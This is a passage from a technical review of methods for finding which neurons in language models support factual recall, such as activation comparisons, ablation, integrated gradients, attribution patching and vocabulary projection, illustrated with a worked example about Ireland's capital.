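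Wording causes the same problem on a smaller scale. Any two sentences produce different activations in many neurons, so comparing a single Irish prompt with a single Japanese prompt yields a long list of neurons, whether or not they have much to do with either country. *Compared to What?* (2026), a study of models' outputs, recommends comparing the effect of a change in a prompt with the effect of harmless changes such as paraphrases. The same precaution would work for activations. If a neuron's activation differs as much between two paraphrases of the Irish prompt as between the Irish and Japanese prompts, the difference is weak evidence that the neuron is related to either country.

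Using unrelated text as the reference makes broad neurons hard to detect, because such text rarely contains prompts similar to the one being studied. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4 on every question about a capital and 0 elsewhere, and that such questions make up 1 percent of the reference text. Its mean difference on the Irish prompt is 3.96, almost the same as the 4 that a neuron responding only to Ireland's capital would score.

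Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) show this weakness in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, which tests 18 measures of how well a concept describes a neuron. They took concepts that fitted, deleted half of each concept's labels at random and checked whether the score fell, as it should when a description becomes too narrow. The mean difference fell noticeably for only 60 percent of neurons, while the area under the precision-recall curve, the measure Liu and colleagues used, did so for 96 percent. So a neuron with a large mean difference for "Ireland's capital" could still be a neuron for capitals in general.

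### Effects that cancel in the comparison

Neuron C shows the opposite error from D. Removing C raises Dublin's probability to 0.88, so it clearly affects the answer, yet its difference from the Japanese prompt is zero. The two results measure different interventions. Setting C's activation to 0 takes away a contribution that is present on both prompts. Replacing it with its value from the Japanese prompt changes 3 to 3. For a replacement, the direct change in the gap between the two logits is

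$$\big(a_i(x_{\text{Japan}}) - a_i(x_{\text{Ireland}})\big)\; v_i \cdot (w_D - w_L).$$

If the activations are equal, the replacement can't have any effect, direct or indirect. A neuron with an activation difference of zero therefore can't be a reason the model answers these two prompts differently, though the Irish answer may still depend on it.

Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, found neurons in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model, that affect its answers but have nearly the same activation on every question. The model answered ten questions about capitals, each with two options such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Yavuz selected 12 neurons for their effect when zeroed. Zeroing all 12 reduced the gap between the correct and incorrect letters by 27 percent, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. Replacing the 12 neurons' activations with their activations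 from other capital questions also barely changed the gap. Their activations had a typical deviation of 0.12 across questions, compared with a typical size of 2.53, and one of the 12 was the strongest single neuron on all ten questions.

Ranking neurons by how much their activation differs between capital questions would have skipped these neurons, which would have been correct if the goal was to find neurons specific to Paris or Dublin. The answer depends on them, so zeroing alone would have made them look like neurons for capitals, but Yavuz found no evidence that they carry information about the particular question. They may help with the task or the multiple-choice format.

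### Entity cells

*Friends and Grandmothers in Silico* (Yona, Barzilay and colleagues, 2026) uses activation differences to search for single neurons that represent a person, place or work. It calls these neurons entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that responds only to one's grandmother. The search covered seven models and 200 popular entities, mostly from PopQA.

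For each entity, the team inserted the name into phrases such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and recorded every neuron's activation at the last token of the name. They converted the activations to z-scores using 399 generic prompts, then ranked the neurons by a stability score:

$$S_i = \frac{\big(\text{mean of } z_i \text{ over the entity's prompts}\big)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z_i \text{ over the entity's prompts} + \epsilon}.$$

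The score is high for neurons whose activation is far from its usual level on every prompt about the entity. A neuron that responds to prompts about Trump's origin but not to prompts about his role has a large standard deviation, so it ranks lower. The top-ranked neuron becomes the candidate cell.

The denominator can dominate the ranking when there are few prompts, and the team used only two per entity. A neuron with z-scores of 6.0 and 6.1 scores about 730, while one with z-scores of 20 and 24 scores 242. Among hundreds of thousands of neurons, some will have nearly equal activations on two prompts by chance. The team also measured activations at the final token of the generic reference prompts but at the name in the entity prompts, so a neuron that responds to names in general could get a high z-score. However, the method chose a different neuron for almost every entity, so such neurons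 didn't dominate the ranking.

In Qwen2.5-7B, which has 28 layers, 99 percent of the top-ranked cells were in layers 0 to 5. The two exceptions were for "Power" and "Saw", titles that are also ordinary words. The score doesn't favour early layers, so this concentration is a real pattern in the model. It makes sense if the model identifies an entity before retrieving facts about it.

Yona and colleagues then tested the cells in two ways. One was to suppress each cell by multiplying its activation by numbers from 1 down to −3. Multiplying the activation of Barack Obama's cell by −3 reduced a normalised measure of recall about Obama from 1.0 to 0.12, while recall about Donald Trump was still 0.996. An automated check found that suppressing 131 of the 200 cells caused a substantial loss specific to the cell's entity without damaging the model generally. The cell for Dublin, in layer 4, passed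 this check.

This intervention is stronger than removing the neuron. A neuron with an activation of 5 normally adds five times its output vector. Multiplying the activation by −3 makes it subtract fifteen times that vector, which could cancel information that other neurons supply. The test shows that the cell can selectively disrupt recall, but not that recall would fail if the cell were set to zero, so the paper goes too far in describing the cells as necessary.

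For the second test, the team replaced the name in a question with "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?". They set the internal vector at X to an average over entities and then set one cell to a value typical of its entity. They used 109 questions for which the model's top five predictions included a correct first token when the real name was given. Activating the correct entity's cell put a correct token back in the top five for 63.3 percent of the questions. The rate was 1.8 percent with the average vector alone, and the same when they activated another entity's cell. Activating more cells raised the number of entities that passed only from 41 to 42 of 79.

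The wrong-neuron control makes this convincing evidence that the neurons carry information about particular entities, since strongly changing an arbitrary neuron's activation doesn't produce the right answer. But the 63.3 percent is probably too high, because the team tried nine strengths for each entity, up to 200 times the neuron's normal departure from the average, and reported the best result.

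The cells seem to respond to an entity rather than to one spelling of its name, but this is less certain. The same Obama cell ranked first for most misspellings of the name, the FBI's cell was the same for the acronym and the full name, and the cell for Paris was the same in several languages. But in the published list, Japan shares a cell with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with the football club Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, which is where the team read the activations. Mexico and New Mexico have different cells, so the final word can't be the whole explanation.

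The results were much weaker outside the Qwen2.5 family. The instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B kept the same top cell for 190 of the 200 entities, and 123 cells passed the suppression check. In Qwen3-8B, only 42 entities remained once the team also required correct answers with the name present. The other families did worse still:

| Model | Cells passing suppression, of 200 | Of those, passing activation |
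|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 131 | 75 |
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo, suppression also damaged recall of facts about the control entity. The top neurons in these model families were also spread over more layers, including deeper ones. Ranking by stability always produces a top neuron, but in most of these models that neuron usually failed the tests.

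Neuron D, which responds to Ireland, may contribute to the answer even though it doesn't directly favour "Dublin" over "London". If D were an entity cell in an early layer, B might become active only because D had written information about Ireland to the residual stream. Comparing activations can reveal such a neuron even though its output doesn't resemble the answer, provided that the researcher measures activations at "Ireland" as well as at the end of the prompt. But an entity cell for Ireland would probably support recall of the country's currency and president as much as its capital, so it would be a neuron for the subject rather than for this fact.

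### Recall against reasoning

Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, asked which parts of a model support recall in general. One recall prompt was "What is the capital of France?". The matching reasoning prompt stated in an "if" clause that Paris is France's capital and that France is in Europe, then asked which continent Paris is in. The researchers also used puzzles in which the model must infer an unfamiliar language's grammar from a few translated sentences. They compared activations in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct at the last token of each prompt, using Cohen's d and a significance test.

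About a third of all MLP neurons passed a strict threshold of $|d| > 1$, which is far too many for a list of factual-recall neurons. Differences between the example prompts may explain this. One has six words, while the other has 17, contains a conditional and states the relevant facts, so a neuron that responds to "if" would pass.

The team then disabled the layers, attention heads and neurons that they had classed as specialised:

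| Components disabled | Change in recall | Change in reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | −15% | −2% |
| Reasoning | −3% | −14% |
| Random control | −2% | −2% |

The symmetry is good evidence that the comparison found something functional, since general damage would have hurt both tasks. It is weak evidence about neurons, however, because the team disabled all three kinds of component together, and the layers or heads may account for most of the effect. The sample was also small, with 30 recall prompts, so a drop of 15 percentage points would be four or five answers.

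### Removing the most selective neurons

In an experiment on literary style, removing the most selective neurons appeared to improve the behaviour they were supposed to support. *Atomic Literary Styling* (Enkhbayar, 2025) compared GPT-2 Medium's activations on Herman Melville's story *Bartleby, the Scrivener* with its activations on an imitation by GPT-4. Of the 32,768 neurons in the last eight layers, 83 percent had significantly different activations on the two texts. Enkhbayar ranked them by the absolute value of Cohen's d and zeroed the top neurons in one layer while the model wrote continuations of Melville. Zeroing one neuron lowered a style score by 13 percent, but zeroing 50 raised it from 0.793 to 0.997.

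Enkhbayar concludes that neurons can respond to literary text and still interfere with writing it. That's possible, because reading a style and producing it are different tasks, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. The score combined only short words, sentence length and commas, the test used three prompts, and Enkhbayar reports no control with random neurons. Amplifying selective neurons also produced more short words, longer sentences and more commas, so the score may rise with any disturbance to the model, whether neurons are strengthened or removed.

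Better-controlled experiments also show that the most selective neurons are not always the ones whose removal does the most damage. Verma and colleagues shuffled the words within sentences and identified language neurons separately for normal and shuffled text. In Llama-3.2-1B, zeroing the Hindi neurons identified only for normal text, which distinguished real sentences from scrambled ones, multiplied perplexity by 1.08. Zeroing those identified for both kinds of text multiplied it by 2.79, while the random controls stayed close to 1. In *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026), removing neurons selective for the "agent" of a sentence, meaning whoever performs the action, hurt two smaller models but improved two larger ones. However, the team retrained the models after the removal, which gave them a chance to adapt.

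Researchers had seen this earlier in image classifiers. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) reviews evidence that units selective for one class of image were no more important than unselective ones, and that networks could work well after training that discouraged selectivity. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that removing class-selective units from a trained ResNet-50 did less damage than removing random ones.

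Selectivity does sometimes predict how much a neuron affects the model's output. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) reports that zeroing neurons selective for a culture mainly raised perplexity on text about that culture, while zeroing random neurons had a negligible effect. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) provides the tightest comparison because it contrasts two senses of the same word, such as "match" or "light". In models of up to 345 million parameters, replacing the activations of sense-selective neurons with their averages changed predictions three to five times as much as doing the same to matched groups of neurons. In models with 12 to 13 billion parameters, the ratio was only 1.2 to 2.1. Removing the neurons for one sense in GPT-2 made the model worse on sentences with that sense and left its performance on the other sense almost unchanged.

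## Scores that use gradients

Comparing activations ranked neuron D first for Ireland's capital because activations don't measure a neuron's effect on the answer. The gradient of Dublin's probability with respect to a neuron's activation measures this effect as the rate at which the probability changes when the activation rises slightly, including how every later layer responds. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, computes this rate for all neurons in one backward pass.

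### Gradient times activation

Let $p(a_i)$ be the probability of the answer as a function of neuron $i$'s activation, with the prompt and the other neurons in its layer held fixed. Removing the neuron costs $p(a_i) - p(0)$. If $p$ were a straight line, this cost would equal the slope times the distance to zero:

$$p(a_i) - p(0) \approx a_i\,\frac{\partial p}{\partial a_i}.$$

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which keeps the slope of the curve and discards its curvature. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) derived the score this way in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* and used it to look for neurons behind models' knowledge of different cultures. They filtered out neurons that also scored high on control questions, which left less than 1 percent of all neurons. Suppressing these lowered performance on cultural tests by up to 30 percent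 and had little effect on general language tests. So the approximation is good enough to find influential groups of neurons, at least with some filtering.

In the example with two cities, Dublin's probability is 0.62. At that point, the probability rises at a rate of 0.235 per unit increase in the gap between the logits. Each unit of activation in neuron B adds one unit to the gap, and each unit in neuron C subtracts half a unit.

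| Neuron | Activation | Gradient | Gradient times activation | True effect of removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0.235 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
| C | 3 | −0.118 | −0.35 | −0.26 |
| D | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The score identifies B as the only neuron that supports the answer and C as the one that opposes it. The sizes are slightly off because the probability curve bends.

D scores zero because it raises both cities equally and, in this example, does nothing else. Suppose D were in an early layer and B's activation were always half of D's. Backpropagation would then include D's effect through B, giving D a gradient of 0.118 and a score of 0.47, the same score as B. That would be correct, since removing D would also switch off B. A neuron can therefore get a positive score even if its output doesn't directly favor "Dublin", provided that later neurons turn that output into support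 for the answer.

### When the curve is flat

The approximation is very inaccurate when the answer's probability is already close to 1. Suppose the probability is $\sigma(6a - 2)$, where $a$ is the neuron's activation and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid. At $a = 1$, the probability is 0.98. Removing the neuron reduces it to 0.12, a loss of 0.86. Gradient times activation estimates a loss of only 0.11, because the curve is almost flat at $a = 1$.

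This is a problem for research on facts because the curve flattens as the model becomes more confident that the answer is "Dublin", so the score increasingly understates the neurons responsible for that confidence.

Differentiating the gap between the logits instead solves part of the problem. In this example the gap is $6a - 2$, which is linear in $a$, so gradient times activation gives exactly the 6 units that removal would take away. Arora and colleagues use a logit gap for this kind of calculation. However, Kramár and colleagues point out that the gap depends on which wrong answer one picks, and may not mean much if several completions are plausible. A logit gap also avoids only the nonlinearity of the final softmax, not that of the layers between the neuron and the logits.

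Shifting a single neuron's activation usually changes the probability of the correct answer roughly linearly. *Neuron Empirical Gradient* (Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga, 2024) tested this on factual prompts by shifting the activations of randomly chosen neurons by up to 2 in either direction. It counted a neuron as linear if the shift and the probability had a correlation of at least 0.95. In six of the seven models, 92 to 97 percent of the neurons were linear, while in Qwen2.5-7B 65 percent were. A single neuron is one of hundreds of thousands, so it usually changes the probability too little for the curve to bend much.

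That result is reassuring about typical neurons, but those aren't the ones researchers are looking for. The team also tested the 100 neurons with the largest gradients on each prompt in four models, and 88 to 96 percent of them were linear. This test is also inconclusive, because a neuron on a flat part of the curve has a small gradient and wouldn't be among those 100.

### Integrated gradients and knowledge neurons

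Integrated gradients deals with flat regions by averaging the slope over the whole route from a baseline activation to the actual one, instead of taking the slope at the end. With a baseline of zero, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial p}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a_i)\, d\alpha.$$

In the example with the sigmoid, the slope is 0.63 at the start, rises to 1.5 when the activation is a third of the way up, and falls to 0.11 at the end. The average is 0.86, which is exactly the cost of removal. A computer approximates the integral by evaluating the gradient at evenly spaced points:

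$$\mathrm{IG}_i \approx \frac{a_i}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial p}{\partial a_i}\!\left(\frac{k}{m}\,a_i\right).$$

With $m = 20$ steps, the sum comes to 0.85.

Dai and colleagues defined knowledge neurons with this 20-step sum. In BERT-base, which has 12 layers and 36,864 MLP neurons, they scored each neuron at the blank where the model predicts the answer. For each prompt, they kept the neurons that scored above a fifth of the highest score, then discarded those that didn't recur across paraphrases. For the fact that Dublin is Ireland's capital, this left two neurons, one in layer 9 and one in layer 10. The average across all facts was about four neurons.

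The threshold is relative, so if any neuron has a positive score for a prompt, the procedure selects at least one, whether the top score is 0.3 or 0.003. A "knowledge neuron" is therefore a neuron that scored among the highest for a fact, but it may have mattered little.

If only one neuron's activation changes, the integral equals the effect of removing that neuron, by the fundamental theorem of calculus, but computing it takes 20 forward and 20 backward passes instead of one run. Scoring every neuron in BERT-base separately on nine prompts for one fact would require about 6.6 million gradient evaluations, yet Dai and colleagues report an average of 13.3 seconds on their graphics processors. The computation must therefore raise many neurons' activations together, so that each backward pass gives gradients for all of them.

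*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced integrated gradients, originally for the inputs of a network, such as the pixels of an image. The method moves all the inputs together along a straight line from a baseline to their actual values. The resulting scores add up to the total change in the output between the baseline and the actual input, a property called completeness.

The drawback of completeness is that a neuron's score can differ from the effect of removing it. In the example with two cities, raising the first three neurons together from zero increases Dublin's probability from 0.50 to 0.62, a change of 0.12. A scores 0, B scores 0.49 and C scores −0.37, which add up to 0.12. The separate removal effects were 0, 0.44 and −0.26, which add up to 0.18. The totals differ because the integrated scores divide up the three neurons' combined effect, while each removal effect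 measures the change when one neuron is removed and the other two stay.

### Choosing a baseline

Zero is a natural baseline for a neuron that is usually inactive. But an always-on neuron such as A is rarely or never zero, so a large score may show only that the model works badly in an unusual state. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) make this objection to zeroing neurons in experiments in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, and use values from another prompt instead. They report similar results with zeros or averages.

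The choice of baseline can change the scores a lot. The nearly constant neurons that Yavuz found in Qwen3-0.6B would get high scores with a baseline of zero, but scores near zero with a baseline taken from another capital question. A baseline of zero is suitable for finding the neurons the answer depends on, while one from another capital question is suitable for finding those that make the answer Dublin rather than Paris.

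Cao, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *One Mind, Many Tongues* that a neuron with an activation of zero still carries information, so they don't use zero as the baseline for integrated gradients. Their method, MATRICE, makes altered copies of the prompt, each with one token replaced by a token meant to be uninformative. For "The capital of Ireland is", one copy replaces "capital" and another replaces "Ireland". MATRICE uses the model's internal vectors for each copy as a baseline, computes integrated gradients from each baseline, and adds up the results.

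This is sensible, since a baseline without "Ireland" isolates what the country contributes and one without "capital" isolates what the relation contributes. But adding up the scores mixes these contributions together, and the amount of computation grows with the length of the prompt. The replacement token is also questionable for left-to-right models like GPT. Cao and colleagues use a mask token for BERT-style models, which are trained on sentences containing masks. For left-to-right models they use the end-of-sequence token, which normally marks the end of a text. Placing it in the middle of a sentence may put the model in as unfamiliar a state as zeroing a neuron does.

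### Attribution patching

If the baseline comes from a reference prompt and we use a single gradient instead of an average over many, the result is attribution patching:

$$\mathrm{AtP}_i = \big(a_i(x) - a_i(x_{\text{ref}})\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}(x).$$

Here $x$ is the prompt of interest, $x_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference prompt, and $m$ is the output measure, such as the probability of "Dublin" or a gap between two logits. The score estimates how much $m$ would fall if we replaced the neuron's activation with its value from the reference prompt. Computing the score takes two forward passes and one backward pass (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023, *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*). That paper scores connections between components rather than single neurons.

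Han and colleagues explain why the score needs both the gradient and the activation difference. A sentence beginning "The keys on the table" requires "are", while one beginning "The key on the table" requires "is". Many neurons respond differently to "keys" and "key", but some of these have no effect on the verb, and multiplying by the gradient removes them. Other neurons may affect the verb in the same way on both prompts. Multiplying by the activation difference removes those.

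With the capital of Ireland as the prompt and the capital of Japan as the reference, only neuron B has a nonzero score. It has both an activation difference and a nonzero gradient, and it scores $2 \times 0.235 = 0.47$. A's activation is 8 on both prompts, and its gradient is zero. D has a large activation difference, 4, but its gradient is also zero. C has a nonzero gradient but no activation difference.

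D's score of zero depends on comparing Dublin with London. In Han and colleagues' tests, $m$ is the gap between the correct answers to the two prompts, which here would be Dublin and Tokyo. If D raises the logits of Dublin and London by 2 and leaves Tokyo's alone, it adds 2 to that gap, as much as B does. A neuron that responds to Ireland and promotes cities in that part of the world helps to explain why the answer isn't Tokyo. Whether it belongs on the list depends on the question, so the researcher has to choose a reference prompt and competing answer that fit the question.

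Han and colleagues applied attribution patching to 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning, using six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. For each task, they selected the top 0.1 percent of neurons among those with positive scores. When they replaced these neurons' values with those from an alternative prompt, accuracy fell by an average of 25.9 percent on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 percent on tasks in other domains. This is strong evidence that attribution patching finds neurons that matter for a particular kind of task. But each set contained more than a thousand neurons, and the experiment didn't test whether the method can find the few neurons behind one fact.

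### Where attribution patching goes wrong

Kramár and colleagues looked for components that attribution patching underrates. They consider underrating more serious than overrating, because researchers can detect an overrated neuron by replacing its activation and observing the effect, but they never select an underrated neuron for this check.

One cause is flat curves, as in the sigmoid example. In their experiments this mostly affected attention, where a softmax sets the weight of each earlier token. Their improved method, AtP*, recomputes this softmax exactly and uses the gradient only for the rest of the network. For MLP neurons they take the activation after the neuron's own nonlinearity, so the estimate doesn't have to approximate that nonlinearity.

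The other cause is cancellation. Suppose a neuron's output directly raises the log probability of "Dublin" by 1.00 but also affects later layers in a way that lowers it by 0.90, for a total effect of 0.10. If the gradient-based estimate of the indirect effect is −0.99, an error of only 10 percent, the estimated total is 0.01 and the neuron drops far down the ranking.

AtP* addresses this problem with a step called GradDrop. It blocks the gradient through one layer's output at a time, computes an estimate for each blocked layer, and averages the absolute values. Some of the blocked layers will lie on the path of the indirect effect, and blocking them stops the direct and indirect effects from cancelling.

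In the test for neurons, Pythia-12B had to name Spain as the country of Barcelona, with Beijing and China as the reference. GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the most underrated neurons. Two of the three neurons that the team singled out had direct effects 5.35 and 12.2 times their total effects, which is what cancellation would produce. The third had no direct effect, so its low rank must have had another cause, perhaps two indirect effects that cancelled. Even without GradDrop, only a small minority of neurons were underrated. GradDrop also helped less when the team averaged over many prompts, because cancellation depends heavily on the particular pair of prompts. Someone who already averages over paraphrases of the Irish prompt may gain little from the extra computation.

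Because GradDrop averages absolute values, it would list B and C together as influential neurons without showing that one supports "Dublin" and the other opposes it.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, correct the estimate by adding the curvature term that the first-order approximation discards:

$$m(a+\delta) - m(a) \approx \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\,\delta + \frac{1}{2}\,\frac{\partial^2 m}{\partial a^2}\,\delta^2,$$

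where $\delta$ is the change in activation. In the example with the sigmoid, this raises the estimated cost of removal from 0.11 to 0.41, still less than half the true 0.86. Splitting the change into five steps and correcting each one gives 0.89. The size of the correction relative to the original estimate also serves as a warning sign. Here it is nearly three times as large, far above the value of 0.3 at which Zhang and Wang suggest distrusting an estimate.

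They find that most of the curvature comes from the network after the component, and that the shape of the neuron's own activation function gives almost no information about it. For activations measured after that function, their correction reduced the error by only 2 to 7 percent. They attribute this small reduction to the nearly linear relation between these activations and the output.

Their results on factual prompts are less encouraging. They measured the average error for the five components with the largest true effects, as a share of the range of true effects. Most of these tests were of attention heads. Attribution patching was off by 42 to 69 percent on factual prompts, compared with 15 to 22 percent on prompts where the model must choose the correct name from two. Correcting for curvature helped only modestly on factual prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B, for example, the five-step version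 reduced the error from 53 to 49 percent.

Curvature may not explain most of that error. Integrated gradients for a single component should approach the true effect as the number of steps grows, so a large error should shrink quickly. On the factual prompts in three smaller models, integrated gradients and the five-step correction agreed to within about half a percentage point, but both remained 32 to 64 percent away from the direct measurement. Two different approximations of the same quantity that agree this closely have probably both converged. The remaining error seems more likely to come from a mismatch between what they estimate and what the direct test measures, though the published results don't identify one.

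### Relevance patching

Relevance patching keeps the single backward pass of attribution patching but changes the slopes it uses. *RelP* (2025) introduced the method and reports that its scores match the effects of direct interventions more closely than attribution patching's do, particularly for the residual stream and the outputs of whole MLP layers. Arora and colleagues, who developed the method concurrently, were the first to apply it to individual neurons.

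The method leaves the forward pass unchanged but replaces the nonlinear steps with straight lines in the backward pass. For Swish, which multiplies its input $z$ by the sigmoid of $z$, it treats the sigmoid as a constant. This replaces the tangent that an ordinary gradient follows with a line from the origin to the point on the curve. At an input of 2, Swish outputs 1.76, so setting the input to zero would lower the output by 1.76. The true slope at that point is 1.09, so slope times input gives 2.18, an overestimate. With the sigmoid held at 0.88, slope times input gives the correct value of 1.76.

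The method also treats the normalisation factor, by which the model rescales the residual stream, as a constant when computing gradients. It halves the gradient wherever the model multiplies two varying quantities, as when a gated neuron multiplies its gate by its other input. Without this half rule, each quantity would receive credit for the entire product, and the total credit would double at every such step.

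Arora and colleagues compared the method with integrated gradients on the choice between singular and plural verbs. It did better in almost all settings and used one backward pass instead of ten. They used this score to find the small sets of about 200 neurons in their verb experiment. It also did better than integrated gradients when they had no matching reference sentences and used a baseline of zero, which is useful for facts that lack an obvious counterpart.

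The method also freezes the attention weights, which seems a real limitation for factual recall. A neuron at the token "Ireland" might matter because it makes the final token attend more strongly to "Ireland". With the weights frozen, the neuron's score doesn't include this effect.

In another experiment, the same team used 50 questions such as which city is the capital of the state containing Dallas. From a group of neurons associated with naming capitals, they took the one with the highest score, which is in layer 23. By multiplying its activation by factors between 0 and 2, they could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of the questions. The neuron has a large effect on whether the model says "Austin", but it has a similar effect for many other states, so its high score seems to reflect a role in naming capitals in general.

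### Measured slopes

Zhao and colleagues took a more empirical approach. They fitted a straight line to the probabilities from their experiment with shifted activations and called its slope the neuron empirical gradient. Since measuring one neuron on one prompt takes 100 runs, they looked for a cheap substitute and arrived at NeurGrad:

$$\bar{G}_i = \frac{\partial p}{\partial a_i}\,\mathrm{sign}(a_i).$$

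In Llama2-7B, this formula had a correlation of 0.81 with the measured slopes, compared with 0.54 for integrated gradients and 0.30 for the plain gradient. It took 0.16 seconds per prompt, while integrated gradients took 19.3.

The sign in the formula is puzzling because a gradient is by definition the slope for small shifts, so multiplying it by anything should make it match the measured slope less well. In the two BERT models, however, the plain gradient had a correlation of about −0.9 with the measured slope. One possible explanation is that the experiment's positive shifts increased the size of an activation rather than its value, moving negative activations further below zero. That would reverse the slope for every negative activation, and BERT's average activation is slightly negative. *Linear Effect of Neuron Activations in Transformer-based Language Models* (Zhao, Jiang and Yoshinaga),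 an earlier report on the same method, gives the formula with the opposite sign, which is another reason to check the sign convention before using the formula.

NeurGrad also measures something different from the other scores in this section, because it leaves out the size of the activation. It ranks a neuron with an activation of 0.01 and a slope of 1 above B, whose slope is 0.235, even though removing that neuron would lower the output by only about 0.01, while removing B lowers it by 0.44. The slope shows how much influence a neuron would have if someone adjusted it. An engineer needs this to change the model's answer, but finding where the current answer came from requires multiplying the slope by the activation, or by the activation's difference from a baseline.

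### What the scores cost

The table gives the number of passes needed to score all MLP neurons on one prompt. Numbers that depend on the model are for Llama-3.1-8B.

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each neuron in turn | about 459,000 | 0 |
| Gradient times activation | 1 | 1 |
| NeurGrad | 1 | 1 |
| Attribution patching | 2 | 1 |
| Relevance patching | 1, or 2 with a reference prompt | 1 |
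| AtP* with GradDrop, neurons only | 2 | 33 |
| Integrated gradients, 20 steps, one layer at a time | 640 | 640 |

Zhang and Wang's correction doesn't fit in the table because it requires an extra backward pass for every neuron it corrects. They therefore compute the uncorrected score first and correct only the doubtful cases. On one task with GPT-2, this achieved 97 percent of the full correction's improvement with 28 percent of the computation.

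For a short prompt, even the most expensive score in the table takes a tiny fraction of the computation that exhaustive removal needs.

### Interactions between neurons

Every score in this section assigns one number to each neuron, so none shows how neurons work in combination. For example, two neurons that each have an activation of 1 might be substitutes, with the answer's probability given by the sigmoid of $6a_1 + 6a_2 - 2$. Or they might work only together, with the probability given by the sigmoid of $6a_1a_2 - 2$.

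| | Substitutes | Only work together |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from removing one neuron | 0.02 | 0.86 |
| Loss from removing both | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Gradient times activation, each | 0.0003 | 0.11 |
| Integrated gradients raised together, each | 0.44 | 0.43 |

Gradient times activation makes the substitutes look irrelevant, although the model loses the answer when both are removed. Integrated gradients gives the substitutes almost the same scores as the other pair, even though removing one substitute does almost nothing and removing one neuron from the other pair makes the model lose the answer. The six vowel-promoting neurons that Shilov and colleagues found in Llama-3.1-8B resemble the substitutes, since removing any one of the six did almost no damage.

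Zhao and colleagues tested how well single-neuron slopes predict the result of shifting many neurons at once. The correlation between predicted and actual changes fell as the number of neurons grew, but was still at least 0.7 for 4,096 neurons when the shifts were no larger than 0.5. With shifts of up to 2, it fell to somewhat above 0.5 in Llama2-7B. However, they chose the neurons at random, and neurons that support the same fact seem more likely than random ones to overlap or depend on one another.

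A second-order expansion could in principle reveal such dependence, because it has a term for each pair of neurons. But Llama-3.1-8B has about 105 billion pairs of MLP neurons, and Zhang and Wang leave these terms out of their correction. Removing groups of neurons from a short list of high scorers is much more practical, although the list may miss substitutes with scores near zero.

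## Scores that read a neuron's output vector

Researchers can examine a neuron's output vector directly instead of computing a gradient. The vector has as many entries as the residual stream, so they can multiply it by the unembedding matrix, as the model does with the residual stream after the last block. This method, called vocabulary projection, gives the amount that each unit of activation adds to each token's logit if no later layer changes the result.

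Projection skips everything between the neuron and the unembedding matrix. The remaining calculation is linear, apart from the model's final rescaling, so it needs no gradient. Output vectors also stay fixed after training, so a researcher can project every neuron without running the model.

### What the projected lists look like

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) split a neuron's effect on a token into the projection, which is the same for every prompt, and the activation, which is the same for every token. To test whether the projections mean anything, they took ten neurons per layer from two models and had graduate students look for patterns covering at least four of each neuron's 30 most promoted tokens. One GPT-2 neuron promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda".

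In GPT-2, the students found a pattern in 37 percent of the top tokens, compared with 16 percent for random vectors. In a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia, the figures were 55 and 23 percent. The lists are therefore clearly not random, but most of GPT-2's top tokens fitted no pattern the students could find.

Many neurons also mix several concepts. In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) measured how far a few tokens stand out from the rest of a neuron's projection. Neurons that earlier researchers had tied to a single concept typically ranked around the 90th percentile or higher on this measure, so few neurons have a clean list of top tokens. Their method splits a neuron's weights into several directions, each with its own small set of prominent tokens. Taking successive groups of top tokens from the original list instead gave descriptions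 no better than chance.

This matters less when the search starts from a known answer. To find neurons that support "Dublin", we need only the entries for "Dublin" and its competitors, so a neuron that promotes both Irish cities and hot drinks can still qualify. But the sign of the activation matters, because a gated neuron with a negative activation promotes the tokens at the bottom of its list.

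### The log-probability increase

The simplest score for "Dublin" is the neuron's activation times the projection of its output vector onto that token. In Geva and colleagues' formula, a token's probability is proportional to the exponential of this score, multiplied by a factor for what the residual stream already contains. The score can compare one neuron's effect on two tokens, because they share the softmax denominator, but not two neurons' effects on one token, because each neuron changes the denominator by a different amount.

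A four-token example from Yu and Ananiadou shows this problem. The starting logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the first token is the answer. The last column below gives the change in the natural logarithm of the answer's probability.

| Added to the four logits | Answer's probability | Change in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.03 | 0 |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 0.20 | 1.81 |
| 6, 4, 4, 4 | 0.20 | 1.81 |
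| 6, 2, 2, 2 | 0.64 | 3.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 3 | 0.01 | −1.63 |

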